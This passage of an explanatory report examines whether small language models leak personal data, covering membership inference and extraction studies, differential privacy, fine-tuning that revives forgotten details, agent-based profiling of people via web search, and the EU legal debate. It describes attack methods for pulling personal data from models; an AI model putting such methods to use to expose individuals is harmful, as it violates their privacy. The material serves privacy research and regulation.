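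Morris and colleagues used the model's loss, as in the test of Hubble's biographies, and classed every text with a loss below a cut-off as training data. They found that the method's success depended on the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity, and fitted an S-shaped curve to predict how well it would work. They tested the predictions on two larger models. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the first column is calculated from the number of 64-token texts in each dataset.

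| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The small model was about as exposed as the large one when both had the same number of training tokens per parameter. A small model is better protected only when both train on the same corpus. If both trained on 5 billion tokens, the larger model would have 3.2 tokens per parameter, and the method would score about 0.7 on it. The smaller model would have 40 tokens per parameter, and the method would do no better than chance.

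Developers now train most models far beyond this range. Morris and colleagues predict a score of 0.5 for the average text once a model has seen 100 or more tokens per parameter. They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

An attacker with more computing power can do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs much more compute because it compares the target with 128 other models trained on random halves of the data. Their targets had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and were trained in a single pass over 20 tokens per parameter. For such models, the curve from Morris and colleagues would predict results no better than chance. The scores give the probability that the attack ranks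 a training text as more likely to have been in the training data than an unseen one.

| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.59 |
| 85 million | 0.70 |
| 140 million | 0.68 |
| 302 million | 0.69 |
| 489 million | 0.55 |
| 604 million | 0.65 |
| 1 billion | 0.55 |

Hayes and colleagues expected scores to stay constant across model sizes, because the ratio of data to parameters was the same for every model. Instead, the scores varied with no steady trend, possibly in part because of small differences between training runs. Repeating data had a clearer effect. A 44-million-parameter model scored 0.62 after one pass over its data and 0.74 after two passes over half as much, with the same total number of tokens. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the texts this method could identify and those a model could reproduce, so a model that passes one privacy test may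 fail the other.

### One person's risk

All these scores are averages, and a low average can hide a high risk for a few people. Suppose a corpus contains the phone numbers of a million people, and 1,000 of those numbers each appear on hundreds of pages. If a model reproduces half of these 1,000 numbers and one in 10,000 of the rest, it reveals about 600 numbers in total, or 0.06%, but each person in the first group has a 50% chance of exposure.

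People in that group need not be famous. Business directories may have copied a dentist's phone number hundreds of times even if only one page gives the dentist's birthplace. A small model protects such a person much less, since even Hubble's 1-billion-parameter model revealed fairly reliably whether a text was in its training data at 64 copies, though hardly at all at one.

Deduplication gives these people only limited protection. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* compared models trained with and without it. Removing exact repeats cut the share of passages that a model could reproduce from 3.6% to 1.2% among those with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because some near-copies had survived.

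Unequal risk also has causes other than copies. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but succeeded almost perfectly for some patients. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such averages with a limit that holds for every unit of training data. It compares the model that training produces with the one it would have produced without that unit. For any outcome, such as the model writing a particular address,

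P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

The same limit applies with the two probabilities swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. To achieve this guarantee, the training program caps how far each example can shift the parameters and adds random noise to every update.

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one sequence to the training data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.4, plus δ. If a model trained without the dentist's page would write the dentist's address once in a billion attempts, VaultGemma would write it at most about 7.5 times in a billion.

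The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately. For k sequences, the factor in the standard bound grows to e^(2k), which is about 55 for two sequences and over a million for seven. The guarantee is therefore strong for someone who appears in one sequence but practically meaningless for someone whose phone number is in hundreds of directories.

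VaultGemma may protect people better in practice than this bound implies. Its developers tested it on about a million training passages, and it continued none of them exactly or almost exactly, whereas every earlier and later Gemma model they tested reproduced some.

Differentially private training comes with a large loss of factual knowledge. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. The comparison is not exact, because Gemma 3 was also trained with a newer recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in a test that scores the claims in a model's answers. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% on average and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%.

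Some loss is unavoidable, because a method that stops any one sequence from changing the model much also stops the model from learning facts that appear in only one sequence. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter model would probably not recall most of these facts either, so for a person mentioned on a single page, differential privacy mainly adds a guaranteed limit on what the model can learn.

### Further training on private records

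Fine-tuning a small model, or training it further, on a hospital's or employer's own files can remove much of the protection that small size gives. Fine-tuning may go over a few thousand records several times, with little else for the model to learn, whereas a rare detail in the original training data is mixed in with trillions of tokens.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented job applications, student essays containing real contact details, and clinical cases to which they had added made-up patient identifiers. They then gave the models only a patient's identifier and asked for the diagnosis, which the models could answer reliably only from memory. They mainly compared models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

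In the experiments, training stopped when the loss on held-out text was lowest, as is common practice, and model size had no consistent effect on memorisation. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, but the least when its learning rate was lower. Larger models memorised more when training continued past the stopping point. Smaller datasets also increased memorisation, which is a concern for organisations with few records.

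Rare secrets were the least protected. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 job applications came with a question about the applicant's favourite number. The applications didn't contain the answers, so the model could only memorise them. It memorised them far more strongly when it trained on all 2,000 applications than when it trained on those 20 alone. The ordinary applications kept improving the overall loss, so training went on for longer and repeated the secrets more often. A good overall loss therefore doesn't show that a model has forgotten unusual records.

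Differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model in these experiments, but it also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose penalising tokens that the model predicts much better than a second model trained on the other half of the data. This method preserved far more of the benefit, but it offers no formal privacy guarantee.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to small models. It found that the total amount of personal data a model reproduced rose with its size. But fine-tuning increased that amount more consistently in models below 4 billion parameters than in those with 8 to 12 billion, so small models were more likely to lose some of their advantage.

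Fine-tuning can also bring back details that a model seemed to have forgotten. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took six models of about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters that had learned pairs of names and email addresses, and trained them on unrelated text until recall of the pairs declined. A further short round of training, on data with no real private records, then raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. One model went from 42 to 63 correct addresses out of 100. A matching model that had never seen those addresses stayed at 13, roughly the number that could be guessed.

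The effect was much weaker when the pairs followed no pattern, and it almost disappeared when Li and colleagues had used an unlearning method to suppress the addresses. Still, a test of a small model as released can underestimate what it will reveal after someone adapts it.

### Inference and web search

A model can also reveal personal details about someone who was never in its training corpus. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blog post whose author complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. The first detail points to Melbourne and the second to someone in their late forties. These inferences require general knowledge about cities and television, which even fairly small models have, and some reasoning, at which small models have improved quickly. A model's small size therefore probably gives the blogger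 little protection.

Web search matters even more. Chen and colleagues tried to profile 30 consenting computer-science researchers, starting with only each person's name and employer. They compared models working from memory, models with search, and an agent, which is a program in which a model runs a series of searches and combines what it finds. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for human experts.

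| Method | Facts per person | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 3.7 | 0 |
| Web search | 7.6 | 71 |
| Web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92 |
| Agent | 70.3 | 92 |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100 |

Four of the five models that worked from memory got no facts right, and the fifth was correct 7% of the time. The agent running on GPT-4o took about five minutes per person, compared with 18 for the experts, but it refused to profile 30% of the researchers. The paper claims over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3. A version running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was just as accurate and found 96 facts, but took 21 minutes.

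Researchers are easy targets because universities and publishers put so much structured information about them online. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and an agent would find far less about a typical dentist. Chen and colleagues also did not compare models of different sizes. A small model may be worse at planning searches or distinguishing people with the same name, but it does not need to have stored a footballer's birthplace if it can find and read one of the two pages that give it.

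## Can a small model count as free of personal data in law?

European regulators disagree about whether language models contain personal data. Their joint board adopted the stricter view in December 2024. Under that view, a small model trained on ordinary web text would probably not count as free of personal data, because it usually recalls some facts about famous people, even if it holds nothing about most people.

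The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it does not cover anonymous information. Training corpora clearly contain personal data, and a chatbot's answers can too. It is disputed whether a model's parameters, or weights, also contain it.

If language models legally contain personal data, a retired dentist could ask a developer what a model holds about them and demand that the developer correct or erase it. Any company that kept a copy of the model would be processing personal data and would need a legal basis to do so. If models don't contain personal data, the dentist's rights cover only the training data and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

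### Hamburg's argument

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that models do not store personal data. A name such as Mia Müller enters a model as fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training only adjusts how they relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each one points to a particular person or their property. According to the HmbBfDI, word fragments and the statistical links between them do not point to anyone. The court had not ruled on language models when the paper came out.

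HmbBfDI also doubts that successful attacks prove otherwise. A model's output may match its training data by coincidence, and checking this requires the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. The court counts only means of identification that are legal and do not take disproportionate effort, but attacks on models take expertise, time and money, and some may break German law.

On this view, a model's size makes no difference. A company could keep any model on its own server, and data protection law would not apply to the stored copy. The company could also use the model even if the developer had trained it unlawfully. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

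Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reject the argument about fragments. GPT-4's tokeniser keeps "Müller" whole, and a model's internal representation of the name also depends on the surrounding words, so the model can distinguish the footballers Thomas Müller and Gerd Müller. They add that every computer file consists of numbers that a program has to convert before anyone can read them, yet files can still contain personal data.

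Their criticism is convincing because models can answer newly worded questions about particular people. The point about coincidence is stronger for email addresses, since a model can guess many of them from the prompt. But a reader can check a footballer's birthplace in a newspaper article, without access to the training corpus.

Binns and Edwards concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, and about prompts too vague to single anyone out. In *Language models with and without personal data*, the Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between theirs and Hamburg's. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use an identifying prompt in a given application.

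### The European test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected a blanket answer in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

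- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology, who can get access to the model, and what other information they have. The developer has to supply the evidence. If a regulator can't confirm that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

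The EDPB says a model cannot count as anonymous if it is designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. A general chatbot does not clearly fit that description, but a developer who promotes the chatbot's knowledge of people would find it harder to argue that it doesn't fit.

National authorities must take the opinion into account, but they decide each case themselves. Staufer interprets it to mean that regulators should treat a model as processing personal data unless someone can reliably rule out identification.

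### Applying the test to a small model

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models with more capacity memorise more personal data, but argues that the law should treat language models in general as personal data. Size is therefore relevant to whether a model is anonymous, but the EDPB sets no parameter count below which a model qualifies.

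The example here is a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of web text, that anyone can download. The left-hand column lists factors that the EDPB tells regulators to examine. The other two columns draw on the experiments on memorisation and leakage described earlier.

| Evidence | In the model's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data per parameter | 2,000 tokens per parameter, so it can store only a tiny part of its corpus | Much larger models can have a similar ratio |
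| Reproducing training text | Small models reproduce less than large ones | Pythia-1B still completed 27 of 214 email addresses |
| Membership inference | Simple tests do little better than chance on the average text | They do far better on text with dozens of copies |
| Training method | Differential privacy would limit what each sequence contributes | The guarantee weakens for people who appear in many sequences |
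| Access | None, because anyone can download it | Users can study the parameters, remove filters or train the model further |

The hardest condition to meet is that the likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person, not just on average. Even the 410-million-parameter Pythia recalled at least one of five attributes for 94 of the 100 well-known people in Staufer's test. Some of those attributes are easy to guess, and the GDPR does not protect the dead, but a regulator would need only one clear case. Binns and Edwards point out that famous people have data protection rights too. A small model could therefore fail the test because of what it contains about politicians and film stars, even if it contains nothing about little-known people.

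Running a model on a phone or laptop can keep the user's questions private, but it also gives the user direct access to the parameters, which the EDPB says regulators should consider. Filters on a chatbot's answers may do nothing to stop someone from extracting personal data directly from the parameters. A model that only a company's employees can use faces fewer plausible attacks, so regulators may accept less testing.

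HmbBfDI sees no data protection issue in storing models that organisations run locally. It still recommends filters against extraction, and it requires the whole system to respect people's rights over inputs and outputs.

A small model would have a much better chance of passing if its developer removed personal data before training, or trained it for a narrow task on text that names nobody. Passing could also help companies that use the model, because the EDPB considers that a developer's unlawful training should not affect later use of a model that has since been made truly anonymous. If the model still contains personal data, a company using it should assess whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. In *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects such checks to take considerable effort.

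### Attempts to change the rules

In July 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, word for word and in substance (BfDI, 2025). It opened a public consultation on how developers should handle such data. *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) presents the consultation as a follow-up to the EDPB's opinion.

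A larger change could come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to establish that data is not necessarily personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that this would narrow the definition too much.

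The member states rejected the change. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that it would also let companies train models on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the three institutions negotiate a final text. The current definition applies until they agree on one.

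The Commission's wording probably would not have exempted small models anyway. If a user types a footballer's name and club and the model gives the correct birthplace, the user needs no further information to know who the answer is about. The member states also want the Commission to examine whether the rules are proportionate for small and medium-sized businesses, but that concerns the size of the company, not the model.

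### False statements about real people

A model that has stored nothing about someone can still harm them by making something up. Small models that guess readily are especially prone to this. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected.

The best-known complaints concern ChatGPT, so they show the harm but not how often small models cause it. The first three cases in the table come from Binns and Edwards, and the last from Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. The European organisation noyb campaigns for privacy rights.

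| Complaint | What ChatGPT wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Hanff, 2023 | That Hanff was dead | OpenAI apparently put a filter on the name; Hanff then demanded the deletion of two entire models, apparently without success |
| Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, 2023 | That Hood was guilty in a bribery scandal, in which Hood had in fact been the whistleblower | Hood apparently dropped the defamation case in February 2024 |
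| noyb, for an individual, 2024 | A wrong date of birth | noyb asked for a correction |
| noyb, over a Norwegian man, 2025 | That the man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison | Ireland's data protection authority was still handling the case in October 2026 |

Inaccuracy was also among the reasons that Italy's authority gave for briefly banning ChatGPT in 2023.

A false statement can be personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. In the Norwegian case, the man was identifiable because the output included his full name and details resembling his real life. By contrast, Binns and Edwards suggest that "Mia Müller has lied" may refer to nobody if the model's training data contained no text about a person of that name and the model is only following general associations with "Mia" and "Müller". A question that gives the dentist's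 name, town and profession is much more likely to produce a statement about an identifiable person.

A model could therefore be anonymous and still produce personal data when answering a user's question. HmbBfDI accepts that people can demand the correction or erasure of false outputs, but says the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself.

Correcting a fabrication is difficult because the model may contain no false fact to replace. Deleting the dentist's pages from the training data would leave the model guessing. The developer could train the model to refuse such questions or could filter out the dentist's name, but a filter also affects everyone else with that name. In one American case that Binns and Edwards mention, an AI system attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to an aerospace professor with the same name. Blocking the name would stop the false statements about the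 professor, but also any true ones about either man.

### Checking that a model has forgotten someone

Erasure is much easier to check in a search engine than in a language model, which has no entry linking a name to a web address that could be deleted. Google can delete such a link, and anyone can then search for the name to see whether it worked. People ask Google to remove an average of 47,000 web addresses a month from the results for their names, according to figures that Staufer cites.

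A user can also phrase a question to a model in countless ways, and the same question can get different answers because the program picks tokens partly at random. Binns and Edwards point out that nobody can test every possible input. Suppose a model still reveals the dentist's birthplace for one in every 1,000 wordings. A tester who tries 100 random wordings has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The tester would need about 3,000 wordings to reduce that chance to 5%, and would have to repeat the process for every other fact about the dentist.

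A correct answer does not prove that erasure failed either, since the model may have guessed it. Comparing the probabilities of true and false values, as Staufer does, can reveal facts that the model rarely writes. The method covers 243 kinds of personal detail, from occupation to blood type, and could help a developer answer people who ask what a model holds about them. But the person asking must already know the true values or trust the developer with them, and a low score shows only that the sentences tested did not bring the facts out. Staufer also notes that further training and specially written prompts can often recover information that developers tried to remove.

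Little-known people may be easier to erase from a model than famous ones, because fewer documents mention them. Binns and Edwards think unlearning methods may work best for people with enough online coverage for a model to contain information about them, but not so much that removing it is impractical. They cite tests in which unlearning the first 800,000 documents greatly reduced a model's general performance. Google handled about three million removal requests in five years, so requests on that scale could involve more than 800,000 documents even if each person had little coverage.

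The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to delete the pages about them from the training data and train the model again from the start. This costs far less for a small model than for a large one. However, retraining does not remove anything from copies of the old version that users have already downloaded to their phones and laptops.
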